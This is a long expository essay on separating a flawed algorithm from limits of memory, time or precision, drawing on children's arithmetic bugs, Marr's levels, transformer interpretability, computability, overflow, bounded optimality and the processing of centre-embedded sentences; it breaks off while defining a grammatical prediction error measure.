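# Distinguishing a learned algorithm from the resource limits on its execution

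## Rules, algorithms and the machines that run them

A person or a machine can get a task wrong because the method is faulty, or because there is too little memory, time or precision to carry out a sound method. Programmers, linguists, psychologists and philosophers all rely on some version of this distinction, and so do researchers who study artificial neural networks, where it is harder to draw.

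To find 47 × 36 by long multiplication, a student multiplies 47 by 6 to get 282, multiplies 47 by 30 to get 1,410, and adds the two to get 1,692. Suppose one student tries this without writing anything down, forgets the 282 by the time the 1,410 is ready, and gives a wrong answer. With pencil and paper, the same student gets 1,692. A second student answers 1,452 both mentally and on paper, having never learned to add the carried digit. Six sevens are 42, so this student keeps the 2 and drops the 4, which turns 282 into 242. The same omission turns 1,410 into 1,210. Teachers know this error well. Brown and Skow give the example 56 × 2 = 102 in *Mathematics*, a training unit for teachers.

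Multiplication is the rule, the mapping from inputs to correct outputs that both students are trying to follow. It pairs 47 and 36 with 1,692 but doesn't specify how to get there. An algorithm is the sequence of steps a system uses to work out the output. One rule can have many algorithms; a student could also add up thirty-six 47s. The architecture is the fixed machinery that runs the algorithm, including its basic operations, its memory and the order in which it processes things. A resource limit is a bound on something such as memory, time or precision that restricts how far the algorithm can go. Load is how much of the limited resource an input demands. For a student doing mental arithmetic, 47 × 36 imposes a heavier load than 47 × 6.

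Two further terms come from Noam Chomsky's linguistics. Competence is what a system could do by its internal rule or algorithm without resource limits or interference. Performance is what it does on actual occasions, with those limits and disturbances present. The first student has the competence to multiply numbers of any length, but this student's performance fails at two digits. The second student's competence is itself wrong for multiplication. With unlimited memory, this student would still drop carries, but on longer problems. Competence is therefore an idealisation that deliberately leaves out some real causes, and a claim about it concerns what would happen in conditions that may never arise.

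In *Repair Theory*, a study of children's subtraction, Brown and VanLehn (1980) call the second student's kind of error a bug, which is a precisely defined wrong variation on the correct procedure. They distinguish it from a slip, a failure to carry out a correct step. If a child has a bug, it should be possible to predict which problems the child will get wrong and the exact wrong digits. They accepted a bug only when it generated the answers to an entire test.

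They had good reason to be so strict, since one wrong answer rarely shows whether a student has a bug. Furst and Hitch (2000), in *Separate roles for executive and phonological components of working memory*, asked 30 university students to add pairs of three-digit numbers without making notes. Eighteen of them saw each problem for four seconds and then had to remember it; the other twelve could see it throughout. The first group got 16% of the sums wrong. When they also had to repeat the word "the" once a second, which occupies the inner speech people use to remember digits, they got 32% wrong. Repeating the word made no difference to the group that could see the problem, who got 9 or 10% wrong either way. These students could plainly add, yet among those who had to remember the problem, the most common error that Furst and Hitch could classify was the forgotten carry, as in 245 + 162 = 307,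 which is also what a student with the bug would write.

### Marr's levels, and where memory goes

David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision at MIT in the 1970s, gave the cognitive sciences their usual scheme for separating three levels of description: what a system computes, what steps and representations it uses, and what physical medium it runs in. A description at one level only partly determines the level below. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the scheme with a supermarket cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. At the algorithmic level, it might use decimal digits, starting from the right and carrying whenever a column exceeds nine, or it might use binary, where 89 + 12 = 101 becomes 1011001 + 0001100 = 1100101. At the implementation level, it might be made of cogs or silicon.

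The rule belongs on the first level and the algorithm on the second, but the first student's poor memory is harder to place. The limit isn't part of the function the student computes, because multiplication has no largest case. It isn't one of the steps either, because "keep the first partial product until the second is ready" is the same instruction for two digits as for twenty. That leaves the physical medium. The limit does have some physical basis in the brain, but a description in terms of neurons is too detailed to be useful here. The student fails because the store holds only a few digits for a short time, and a quite different physical store with the same capacity would produce the same failure.

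*From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) lists four levels of analysis. Between the algorithm and the hardware is a level of mechanisms, such as adders, multipliers and memories, which has no separate place in the later, more familiar version with three levels. According to Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015), in *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, several later schemes restored the division by splitting the algorithmic level into the algorithm and the cognitive architecture that executes it. They recommend first stating the computational theory with no limits on its execution, then working out what follows as limits are added. They express the limits as a set of basic operations and the resources each one uses.

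Even with this procedure, which algorithm is worth using depends partly on the architecture. Marr's example was the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies. Someone with fast digital memory, adders and multipliers will compute it with one algorithm, and someone with a laser and photographic plates will use another.

Griffiths and colleagues describe an analysis by Vul and others of an imagined agent that can judge its options only by drawing samples from its beliefs about whether an action will be rewarded. If sampling uses no resources, the best algorithm draws a great many samples and takes the action with the highest expected reward. As each sample uses more resources, the best algorithm changes, until the agent draws one sample and acts on it. It then chooses each action about as often as it believes that action will be rewarded, which looks from outside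 like a mistaken rule for choosing. So besides cutting an algorithm short, a resource limit can lead evolution, learning or training to select a different one. In that case, "wrong algorithm" and "too few resources" both correctly describe the same failure.

### What a transformer does

An artificial neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations on lists of numbers. The operations are arranged in layers, each of which works on the output of the layer before. Numbers called weights determine what each layer does to its input, and they start out more or less random. During training, a program feeds the network examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this a very large number of times. If the network has an algorithm, it is in the weights because training produced it, not because a programmer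 wrote it.

Nearly all recent language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner give the example of "camembert", which might be split into "cam", "emb" and "ert". At each token's position, the network keeps a vector, or list of numbers, called the residual stream. This vector initially encodes the token and its place in the text. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it, so that later layers can use earlier results.

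Most of a layer's components treat each position separately. The exceptions are the attention heads, which copy information from one position to another. For every position *i*, a head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The weight that position *i* gives to position *j* is

a(i, j) = softmax over j of ( q(i) · k(j) / √d )

where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors and the softmax turns a set of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The head's output at position *i* is the sum of all the values v(j), each multiplied by its weight a(i, j). Put less formally, the query and key determine where the head looks and the value determines what it brings back. In models that generate text, a head can look only at its own position and earlier ones. After the last layer, the network turns the final vector into a probability for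 every possible next token. A program picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the network again.

That last detail makes chain of thought possible, which is the writing of intermediate steps by a language model before its answer. A model that has to produce 1,692 directly after "47 × 36 =" must do the whole calculation inside its layers. If it first writes "47 × 6 = 282", the 282 becomes part of the text, and attention heads at later positions can copy it. The model uses these written steps roughly as the first student uses paper.

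Marr's levels fit a trained network awkwardly. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, point out that without further interpretation one can only call the vectors the representations and the network's whole run from input to output the algorithm. This description is true but almost uninformative, since it fits both a network that carries correctly when adding and one that drops every carry. The algorithm of interest is the one that the weights make the network's operations implement. Weights can certainly encode such an algorithm. Millière and Buckner mention RASP, a programming language whose programs a compiler can turn directly into the weights of a transformer. Recovering an algorithm from trained weights is far harder.

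Correct answers also do little to show whether a network has learned an algorithm, because a network that has stored the answer to 47 × 36 gives the same output as one that multiplies. Large networks can memorise labels for millions of items even when the labels are random and there is no principle to learn, and Millière and Buckner treat memorisation as the null hypothesis when a model does well.

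### Probes and interventions

To get past this difficulty, researchers use two main tools to look inside the network. One is the probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the input from the network's internal states. For the sentence "The cat meows for dinner", a probe might take the vector at each word and label the word as a determiner, noun, verb and so on. If the probe correctly labels words that were not in its training data, the vectors contain information about parts of speech.

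A probe may extract information from a network that the network itself does not use. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond: with good enough instruments, somebody could work out the word from the ripples, but the ripples do not represent the word to the pond. Davies and Khakzar also note that a sufficiently flexible probe can memorise the right labels whatever network it is attached to. A simpler probe reduces that risk but can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form.

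In an intervention, a researcher changes a network's internal state and observes what happens to the output. The crudest kind disables a component. A more informative kind, activation patching, copies a state from one run into another. In Millière and Buckner's example, the researcher gives the model "The capital of France is", which it completes with "Paris", and saves its internal states. The researcher then gives it "The capital of Germany is", which normally yields "Berlin", but replaces one component's state with the saved state from the French run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that component carries information about the country that the network uses to produce the answer. By repeating this over many components, researchers can trace which parts of a network matter for a task.

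Neither tool measures competence directly, but together they can narrow down the cause of a failure. Suppose a network gets a long sum wrong. If a probe finds the carried digit in the residual stream, but patching in a different carry does not change the next digit of the answer, the network has the carry but does not use it, like the second student. If patching changes the answer as it should on short sums, and the carry becomes hard to recover only on long ones, a resource limit is the better guess.

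### What each diagnosis predicts

The choice between the two diagnoses matters because they lead to different predictions about untested cases. Falling accuracy on larger inputs is poor evidence on its own, because either fault can cause it. Suppose a student adds columns of digits correctly but drops every carry into the next column. With random digits, a column produces no carry 55% of the time, so this student adds two *n*-digit numbers correctly with probability 0.55 to the power *n* − 1. That is 55% for two digits, 30% for three and 9% for five. Accuracy would also fall smoothly for a student who uses the correct algorithm but has a steady chance of a slip in each column. Which problems fail is better evidence. The student who drops carries always gets 51,234 + 23,451 right, because no column carries, and always gets 27 + 15 wrong. A student who knows the algorithm but runs out of memory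 tends to fail on the longer sum and get the shorter one right.

Extra resources separate the two more clearly. Paper, more time or a problem that stays in view should reduce errors caused by a resource limit, but not those caused by a bug. Computer science has a formal version of this test, in which the same program runs on a larger machine. With people the result can still mislead, because a buggy method gives some correct answers. The University of Melbourne's *Common errors in multiplication* warns teachers that systematic errors may go unnoticed for this reason, so a few right answers on paper do not show that a student has no bug.

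Further training is the least clear of these tests. In a classroom, it is enough for many students to point out a careless error, according to Brown and Skow, whereas a wrong procedure calls for teaching the missing step. But practice also makes a correct algorithm easier to execute. Furst and Hitch cite evidence that extended practice in addition makes carrying less demanding but does little for the recall of number facts, so a student may improve with practice even if the method was already correct. The two kinds of improvement are even harder to tell apart in a neural network, because training that corrects a step and training that lets the network apply the same step further both change the same weights.

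## How computing separates a program from its machine's limits

A programmer can run the same program on a larger machine, which gives computer science an exact way to tell a wrong algorithm from a shortage of resources. Let *P*(*x*, *r*) be the output of program *P* for input *x* on a machine with an amount *r* of some resource, such as memory or time, and let *f*(*x*) be the correct output under the rule. The limit is external to the program if, as *r* grows and *P* stays the same, the output becomes correct on more and more inputs. In the clearest case, each input has some amount of the resource beyond which the output is always correct.

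A program that multiplies but drops carries can fail because of its machine's limits or because of its own error. On a machine with too little memory for the partial products, it may give no answer to 47 × 36. With enough memory, it finishes and prints 1,452 instead of the correct 1,692, and adding more memory will not change that result.

Ordinary programming already separates a program from the limits of the machine running it. According to *Universality*, a set of Princeton University course notes, programmers write a Java program to handle inputs of any length, and if an input is too long for one computer, they can run the same program on a larger one. The theoretical counterpart is the Turing machine, an imaginary device with a finite table of instructions and a tape on which it reads and writes symbols. The tape is unlimited because the Turing machine is a model of programs, not of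 computers.

### A counter and a table

Suppose the rule is to accept a string if it consists of some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s. The string *aabb* is valid, while *aab* and *abab* are not. One program does this with a counter, adding one for each *a* and subtracting one for each *b*. It rejects the string if an *a* comes after a *b*, if the counter would fall below zero, or if the counter is not at zero when the string ends. It also rejects the string if another *a* arrives when the counter is full, which on this machine is at *k*.

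Another program stores a list of the valid strings, from *ab* up to the one with *k* *a*'s, instead of using a counter. It accepts only strings on the list.

On this machine, the two programs give the same output for every input. Both accept valid strings with up to *k* *a*'s and reject everything else, including longer valid strings that they should accept. With more memory, the unchanged counting program can count higher, so it accepts longer strings. The table program gains only blank space after its last entry. It still rejects the valid string with *k* + 1 *a*'s until someone adds that string to the table, which changes the program. The counter also needs far less memory. Ten binary digits are enough to count to 1,023, whereas a list of the valid strings with up to 1,023 *a*'s contains 1,047,552 letters.

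A program can pass the test even if it looks its answers up. For example, a program might first write out as many valid strings as the memory will hold, then check each input against that list. With more memory, it would produce a longer list without any help from a programmer, because it already contains the instructions for making the next entry.

Cognitive scientists have used the same reasoning to defend the idea of unbounded competence. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) argue that treating an ability as unlimited rules out tricks such as storing every pair of input and output, and forces the theorist to specify a method separately from the resources a person has at a given moment. They add that this approach works for machines whose memory is separate from their program. Adding tape to a Turing machine does not change its structure, but adding memory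 to a neural network means adding units, which changes the connections and therefore the network. For such a system, it is not obvious how to raise *r* while keeping *P*.

If nobody can enlarge the machine, one might test it only on inputs that fit comfortably in its memory. *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence* (Sritriratanarak and Garcia, 2023) recommends this for tests of learning, because a real computer matches a Turing machine only while the computation fits in memory. This avoids errors caused by the limit, but it also excludes the only inputs on which the counter and the table could give different outputs. The same paper notes that a table covering every possible input gives the best output every time.

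### Finite machines and unbounded algorithms

Strictly speaking, every real computer is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and a rule for moving from one to the next. Har-Peled's lecture slides, *Algorithms & Models of Computation* (2020), put the number of states at about 2 to the power of the number of bits of memory. O'Reilly's *Computer Science* gives more than 2 to the power 1,000,000,000 states for a computer with one gigabyte of memory.

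No finite automaton can apply the rule about *a*'s and *b*'s correctly to every string. Suppose an automaton has *s* states and reads one *a*, then two *a*'s, and so on up to *s* + 1, restarting each time. There are more inputs than states, so two different inputs, *i* *a*'s and *j* *a*'s, must leave it in the same state. From that state, it processes whatever comes next in the same way. If it correctly accepts *i* *a*'s followed by *i* *b*'s, it will also wrongly accept *j* *a*'s followed by *i* *b*'s. A laptop has finite memory, so it can't apply the rule to every string either, although a beginner can write a program for it.

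In the LessWrong forum post *Can a finite physical device be Turing equivalent?*, Noosphere89 (2025) argues that the right test is whether the same code would handle larger inputs if the memory grew, not whether the device is Turing equivalent in the strict sense. A finite automaton's description would have to change to handle larger inputs. A commenter called jbash objected that real memory cannot keep growing. For example, a program for the 6502, an early microprocessor, cannot use more than 64 kibibytes. Another commenter, β-redex, pointed out that a machine with *n* bits must halt or return to an earlier state within 2 to the power *n* steps. It is therefore possible in principle to work out whether any program on it will ever stop, which is impossible for Turing machines in general.

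Noosphere89 came to see this as mostly a dispute over definitions, which seems right, since the commenters were describing the device and the post was about the code. Diagnosing an error requires a description of the code, because a complete list of the device's states would reproduce every error without showing which ones a larger machine would fix. The device's behaviour alone does not determine which unbounded program it is running, and the philosopher Saul Kripke based a sceptical argument about rules on this gap.

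Compiler writers have stated this separation as a theorem. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular processor, and the compiler for the language CakeML comes with a proof that it does so correctly. But CakeML places no limit on memory or the size of whole numbers, while processors limit both. *Do You Have Space for Dessert?* (Gómez-Londoño, Åman Pohjola and colleagues, 2020) explains that the original theorem therefore had an exception: the compiled program behaves like the source program unless it stops early with an out-of-memory error. Under this theorem, running out of memory can cut a CakeML program's output short but cannot make it wrong. For example, the compiled version of a program that prints "y" forever may stop, but it will print only y's. The paper then defines a condition under which a program has enough memory, and proves that the compiled program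 behaves exactly like the source when that condition holds.

### Overflow

Other machines return a wrong result when a number exceeds their limits. An adder with eight binary digits, or bits, can hold numbers up to 255, and if it adds 200 and 100, the result is 44. It adds the digits correctly, since 11001000 + 01100100 = 100101100, which is 300 in binary. But that number has nine bits, and the adder keeps only the last eight, 00101100, which is 44.

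When the true sum is above 255, an eight-bit adder's answer is too low by 256. This happens for 32,640 of the 65,536 input pairs, and anyone who knows the pattern can predict which pairs will fail and what the wrong answers will be. Brown and VanLehn required this kind of prediction before attributing a bug to a child. But when the true sum is 300, a nine-bit adder built the same way returns 300, so the regularity of the errors does not establish that the eight-bit adder follows a wrong rule.

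The eight-bit adder can be described in two equivalent ways. It adds and keeps as many digits as fit, or it follows the rule of addition modulo 256, in which numbers start again from zero after 255. Under the second description, it makes no errors. With nine bits, that rule has to change to addition modulo 512, while the first description still applies. However, programmers sometimes want the numbers to wrap around. If the correct output *f*(*x*) is the sum modulo 256, the eight-bit adder is always right and widening it creates mistakes. Someone therefore has to settle what the rule is before using the test to classify any error.

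The inputs that exhaust a resource also depend on the algorithm, and they may not be the ones that look hardest. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (2018) describes how a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, can track a difference with two counters, one for increases and one for decreases. Both counters can leave the range the network learned in training even when the difference stays small throughout the sequence.

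McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, uses overflow to discuss when a limit can be ignored altogether. An adder that overflows only at enormous numbers is well idealised simply as an adder, but one that overflows above 7 probably is not. McClamrock requires the idealisation to be close enough to the machine's real behaviour across some normal range of working conditions. There may be no general answer to how close it must be.

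Whether "it adds" or "it counts" is a good description of a machine depends on how often the inputs it fails on come up in a particular use. A counter that goes up a billion times a second runs out of room in about four seconds if it has 32 bits, and in about 585 years if it has 64. For that job, "it counts" describes the 64-bit counter well and the 32-bit counter badly, but eight bits would be plenty for counting the people in a lift. Testing whether a machine improves with more resources doesn't settle the question, because a three-bit adder and an eight-bit adder both work on larger numbers when given more bits. Nor does the proportion of failures over all possible inputs. The three-bit adder, which overflows above 7, gets 28 of its 64 pairs wrong, or 44%, and the eight-bit adder gets almost 50% of its pairs wrong. An adder that fails too often for a particular use may still have a sound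 algorithm.

### Limits inside the program

The definition gives a less intuitive result when the limit is in the code. If the programmer of the counter adds a line that rejects any string with more than 1,000 *a*'s, more memory won't remove the limit, so it belongs to the program. But it seems odd to class this limit with a dropped carry, since changing one number removes it.

One could treat the 1,000 as a setting and count it as part of *r*. To avoid also counting the number of rows in the table as a resource, a reasonable restriction is that raising the setting must not require new information about the correct answers. Changing 1,000 to 2,000 in the counter program requires none, whereas adding a thousand rows to the table requires a thousand more valid strings. Real systems have many limits of this sort. The 6502's limit comes from the length of its memory addresses. A compiled CakeML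 program stops if it tries to create an object whose length doesn't fit in its length field, however much memory is free.

A chess program that always looks six moves ahead raises a similar problem. A faster computer makes it play the same move sooner, so its mistakes are not due to a shortage of time under the definition. Another program uses iterative deepening: it searches one move ahead, then two, then three, until its time is up. A faster computer will make this program search further, and since every game of chess ends, a fast enough one would make it play perfectly, though the improvement need not be steady. Russell and Subramanian (1995) note in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that a program may have the right move only by accident when its time runs out, because further search would have led it to abandon that move. The definition therefore requires the answer to become right and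 then stay right.

Some approximation algorithms get more accurate with more time, and others do not. A program might plan a round trip through a list of cities by always going to the nearest city it has not yet visited. Its route is often longer than the shortest one, and extra time or memory will not shorten it. The algorithm is therefore wrong if the task is to find the shortest route, though it may be right if the task is only to find a reasonable route quickly. Another program might find the square root of 2 by taking a guess *g* and repeatedly replacing it with the average of *g* and 2/*g*. Starting from 1, it gets 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.414216. No finite number of steps gives the exact root, so the program is never correct if only an exact answer counts. It is more sensible to count an answer as correct if it falls within a chosen tolerance, and to require that the program can meet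 any tolerance, however small, given enough time. Under that standard, the limit on the program's accuracy comes from the time available rather than from the algorithm.

Adding resources can also fail to improve performance for reasons outside the algorithm. The psychologist Donald Norman and the computer scientist Daniel Bobrow plotted performance against resources in 1975, and Smith (2003) summarises their account in *Course Handout*. They call a process resource-limited as long as more resources improve its performance, and data-limited once no further processing can help. For example, a sound program for reading postcodes will stop improving when the only ones left are too smudged to read. Norman and Bobrow's curve can also flatten partway up, until the process has enough additional resources to improve again. Doubling the memory might therefore not help, even though quadrupling it would.

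### When the limit selects the program

The programmer who fixed the search at six moves presumably did so because of the clock. If so, the limit is in the program, but a shortage of time explains how it got there. Russell and Subramanian developed a theory of programs chosen in this way. They write *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**) for the expected value of running program *l* on machine *M* in a set of environments **E**, and call a program bounded-optimal if it is

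*l*_opt = argmax over *l* in *L*_M of *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**)

where *L*_M contains all the programs that the machine can run. In words, no other program would do better on that machine. Perfect rationality is a different standard, because it ranges over every conceivable pattern of behaviour, including many that no program could produce in time. A program that searches chess to the end will choose the right move, but it may take 10 to the power 50 times too long.

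The paper gives an example of three procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds to compute answers with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is five seconds, the best program is the five-second procedure. On a machine twice as fast, this program finishes in 2.5 seconds, but its answer still has a quality of 0.5, so the limit on quality is internal to the program. The best program for the faster machine is the seven-second procedure, which now takes 3.5 seconds. The deadline therefore determined which program was best on the slower machine, even though it never interrupted that program.

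Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, which comes close to the test by changing resources. Let *kM* be the same machine made *k* times faster or given *k* times the memory, and let *V*\* be a program's worst result in any environment of complexity *n*. A program *l* meets the standard if there are fixed numbers *k* and *n*₀ such that, for every rival program *l*′ and every *n* greater than *n*₀,

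*V*\*(*l*, *kM*, *n*, **E**) ≥ *V*\*(*l*′, *M*, *n*, **E**)

They describe such a program as "basically along the right lines", since it needs only a faster or larger machine. Their standard is more demanding than the simple definition because one value of *k* has to work for every sufficiently complex environment, and they would not be satisfied if *k* were enormous. This matters for programs like the exhaustive chess program, whose limit is external but which needs a machine no one will ever build. In the exchange with Noosphere89, jbash similarly argued that a useful sense of "can" must account for efficiency, as cryptographers do when they assume that an attacker can perform only a limited number of operations.

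A designer can remove a built-in deadline from a program. Russell and Subramanian do this by running the best program for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on, and keeping the best answer so far. To match a program built for a deadline of *t* seconds, the combined program must complete a stage meant for at least *t* seconds. Because the stages double in length, everything up to the end of that stage takes less than 4*t* seconds. On a machine four times as fast, the combined program therefore does at least as well, whatever the deadline turns out to be, and its answers improve with extra time. But a specialised program may do better on the slower machine, and evolution or training won't necessarily favour the more flexible one.

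Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply bounded optimality to people. They define the best heuristic, or mental shortcut, for a brain *B* as

*h*\* = argmax over *h* in *H*_B of ( E[*u*(result)] − E[cost] )

where *H*_B is the set of heuristics that the brain can execute, *u* is the value of the resulting decision, and the cost covers the time and mental resources used. As in the procedure that Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman recommended, a researcher starts from the problem and then adds the limits. The researcher derives the best algorithm under those limits, compares its predictions with behaviour, and revises the assumptions if they disagree. People do not have to carry out this optimisation themselves. On this account, evolution, learning and development have mostly done it for them.

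Suppose someone who wants to win at least $5 can choose among seven gambles. The second pays between $5.50 and $9.75, so the person takes it without looking at the other five. Lieder and Griffiths give a resource-rational explanation: gathering more information takes time and effort. Yet someone with an hour to spare who used the same heuristic would make the same choice, which would suggest that the heuristic is the source of any missed winnings. This is compatible with the resource-rational explanation, which concerns why the person has the heuristic rather than what it does.

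The second kind of explanation calls for some caution. Researchers can revise the assumed limits after a poor prediction, so a good fit is weak evidence for a limit nobody has measured independently. Lieder and Griffiths themselves say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. They cite evidence that people making simple perceptual decisions gather more information than the optimal trade-off between speed and accuracy requires.

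The method also treats the limits as fixed, so a large enough change in them may require a new analysis, which may select a different algorithm. When performance improves after an increase in resources, either the old algorithm has got further or a new one has replaced it. With software, an engineer can find out which happened by running each program on each machine. In the example with the five-second deadline, the five-second procedure scores 0.5 on both machines, while the seven-second procedure misses the deadline on the slow machine and scores 0.7 on the fast one. The improvement therefore required both a new program and a faster machine. This comparison is much harder to run on a person, who may change methods when given a pencil and paper.

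## Unlimited grammar and limited memory in human language

English lets a speaker put one clause inside another. "The dog ran away" can become "The dog that the cat chased ran away". Repeating the step gives "The dog that the cat that the mouse bit chased ran away", and repeating it once more gives "The dog that the cat that the mouse that the flea annoyed bit chased ran away". Most people have no trouble with one nested clause, struggle with two and give up on three.

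The version with two nested clauses is hard to follow because each inner clause interrupts the one around it, a pattern that linguists call centre-embedding. A reader who has got as far as "the mouse" has read three nouns without reaching any of their verbs. Length does not explain the difficulty. Christiansen and Chater (2015), in *The language faculty that wasn't*, compare this version to "The mouse bit the cat that chased the dog that ran away", which uses the same twelve words and has roughly the same meaning but is easy to follow.

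Noam Chomsky's explanation relies on the distinction between competence and performance, which he set out in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). In language, competence is a speaker's knowledge of the grammar, and Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, lists memory limits, distractions and slips of the tongue among the things that affect performance. On Chomsky's view, the grammar of English generates all of the sentences above, including the ones that nobody can follow. A few rules are enough:

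sentence → noun phrase + verb

noun phrase → noun

noun phrase → noun + "that" + noun phrase + verb

The last rule has a noun phrase on both sides of the arrow, so a speaker can apply it again to part of its own result. This is called recursion, and the rules don't limit how many times it can happen.

Understanding the resulting sentence takes memory, because the verbs come in the reverse order of their nouns: the mouse bit, the cat chased, the dog ran away. A counter like the one that checks strings of *a*'s and *b*'s could confirm that three nouns have three verbs, but it couldn't match them up or tell whether each verb should be singular or plural. A programmer would normally use a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first removed. In a 1963 chapter on language users as finite devices, George Miller and Chomsky traced the difficulty to short-term memory. Hahn, Futrell and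 colleagues (2022), in *A resource-rational model of human processing of recursive linguistic structure*, describe early models of this kind as limiting the size of the stack or the number of items a person can hold in memory at once. The rules stay the same whatever the limit is, just as a program stays the same when it moves to a machine with more memory.

### The argument and its premises

The case for an unlimited grammar can be laid out like this:

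1. People understand sentences less well as the depth of nesting increases.
2. Paper, more time or practice lets them understand deeper nesting.
3. A grammar that stopped at some depth would be no simpler than one that didn't.

Conclusion: the grammar has no limit on depth, and the limit on understanding belongs to memory.

There is plenty of evidence for the first premise. In the studies that Christiansen and Chater review, people read English sentences with two nested clauses in the same intonation as a list of random words, found them hard to paraphrase, and judged them ungrammatical. Other studies, including Miller and Isard's 1964 recall experiment, show that such sentences are also hard to memorise. Researchers have found similar limits in French, German, Spanish, Hebrew, Japanese and Korean. People also rarely produce these sentences. In collections of text and speech from seven European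 languages, Karlsson (2007) found that double nesting was rare in writing and almost entirely absent from speech.

That rarity is consistent with a memory limit, since speakers would avoid sentences that they and their listeners can't handle. But it also means that learners rarely encounter double nesting, so they might never learn a rule that covers it.

The second premise has more support for paper than for practice. Readers with the three-clause sentence in front of them can cross out the innermost noun and verb, "the flea annoyed", then the next pair, and so on until only "The dog ran away" is left. But they could do this as a puzzle, without using whatever they normally use to understand speech. Training improves comprehension of sentences with one nested clause, both in adults and in children of three or four. According to Christiansen and Chater, neither training nor clues from the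 meanings of the words help much with two nested clauses.

Writing out a grammar with a limit supports the third premise. To allow at most two nested clauses, the rules need a different kind of noun phrase for each depth:

NP₂ → noun, or noun + "that" + NP₁ + verb

NP₁ → noun, or noun + "that" + NP₀ + verb

NP₀ → noun

Without a recursive rule, a grammar that stops at depth two needs five rules for noun phrases where the unlimited grammar has two, and each further level adds two more. However, one could keep the recursive rule and add a single instruction to stop at depth two, as a programmer might make a counter reject strings above a certain length. The limited grammar would then be only slightly more complicated than the unlimited one, so the added complexity is a weak reason to think that people don't have it. A better reason is that a limit in the grammar should apply to every sentence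 of the same depth, whereas the difficulty people have depends on the words and the language.

### Sentences with a missing verb

"The apartment that the maid who the service had sent over was well decorated" sounds acceptable to many English speakers, but it is ungrammatical because "the maid" has no verb. The complete version has "was cleaning every week" after "sent over". According to Engelmann and Vasishth's *Processing grammatical and ungrammatical center embeddings in English and German*, readers in a 1999 questionnaire by Gibson and Thomas rated such ungrammatical sentences no worse than the complete ones. The readers could presumably look back over each sentence, so having the words on paper did not by itself prevent the mistake.

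Gibson and Thomas attributed the illusion to forgetting. As Frank (2021) explains in *The missing-VP effect in readers of English as a second language*, a reader who has seen three nouns should expect three verbs, but can't keep all three expectations in memory. The reader forgets the expected verb for the second noun, because this frees the most memory, and then expects only two verbs. This would explain why the illusion occurs only when the middle verb is missing.

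Christiansen and MacDonald (2009) found an even stronger effect when people read the sentences one word at a time, judging at each step whether the sentence was still grammatical. On a seven-point scale, these readers rated the ungrammatical sentences as better English than the complete ones. The complete sentences were longer, and the meanings of their words helped readers match nouns with verbs, so the experimenters ran a second version without these differences. They compared "The chef who the waiter who the busboy offended appreciated admired the musicians" with the same sentence with "frequently" in place of "appreciated". Readers still preferred the version missing a verb.

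German readers behave differently. Vasishth, Suckow and colleagues (2009), in *Short-term forgetting in sentence comprehension*, ran seven experiments using eye tracking or self-paced reading. Leaving out the middle verb made English readers faster on the final verb and what followed it, but it made German readers slower. Frank reports that a later experiment found the German pattern in Dutch. Frank and Ernst (2018), in *Judgements about double-embedded relative clauses differ between languages*, found that people's ratings also differed between languages.

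German readers don't forget the middle verb, as they would if memory had room for only two expected verbs. A likely explanation is that German relative clauses always put the verb at the end, so German readers get constant practice at waiting for verbs. Christiansen and Chater cite evidence that native speakers of German and Dutch show the illusion when they read English, although they normally don't in their own language. The difference can't come from a greater general memory capacity, because these are the same people reading in both languages.

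Memory probably still contributes to the illusion, because German readers show it when other demands are heavy. De Vries and colleagues found a similar effect with nonsense syllables. They taught German and Dutch speakers sequences in which *ba* went with *la*, *wu* with *tu*, and *yo* with *no*. In the nested order, *ba wu yo no tu la*, people didn't slow down when *la* replaced *tu*, so they apparently hadn't noticed that the middle pair was broken. People who had learned a crossing order, *ba wu yo la tu no*, did notice such changes. Speakers of both languages therefore seem to have a similar difficulty with nested sequences, which familiar words and constructions can reduce.

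### Networks without a separate grammar

Christiansen and Chater reject the idea that people have an unlimited grammar and a memory that restricts its use. They argue that a theory needs to explain only the limited nesting that people can process, and that a general ability to learn sequences can explain it. They first made this case with neural networks in *Toward a Connectionist Model of Recursion in Human Linguistic Performance* (1999).

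The networks were simple recurrent networks, which read one word at a time, combine it with a copy of their previous internal state, and predict the next word. The internal state has a fixed size and holds everything the network retains about the sentence so far. Nothing in the network corresponds to the rules for noun phrases above, and the network has no separate memory that a researcher could enlarge without changing the rest.

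To measure how well these networks do, the researchers compare the activation of each possible next word with the probabilities given by the grammar that produced the training sentences. The grammatical prediction error is

GPE = 1 − *H* / (*H* + *F* + *M*)

where *H* is the activation on words that could grammatically come next, *F* is the activation on words that couldn't, and *M* measures how far the grammatical words fall short of the activation they should have. Zero means a perfect prediction and one means that all the activation is on ungrammatical words.

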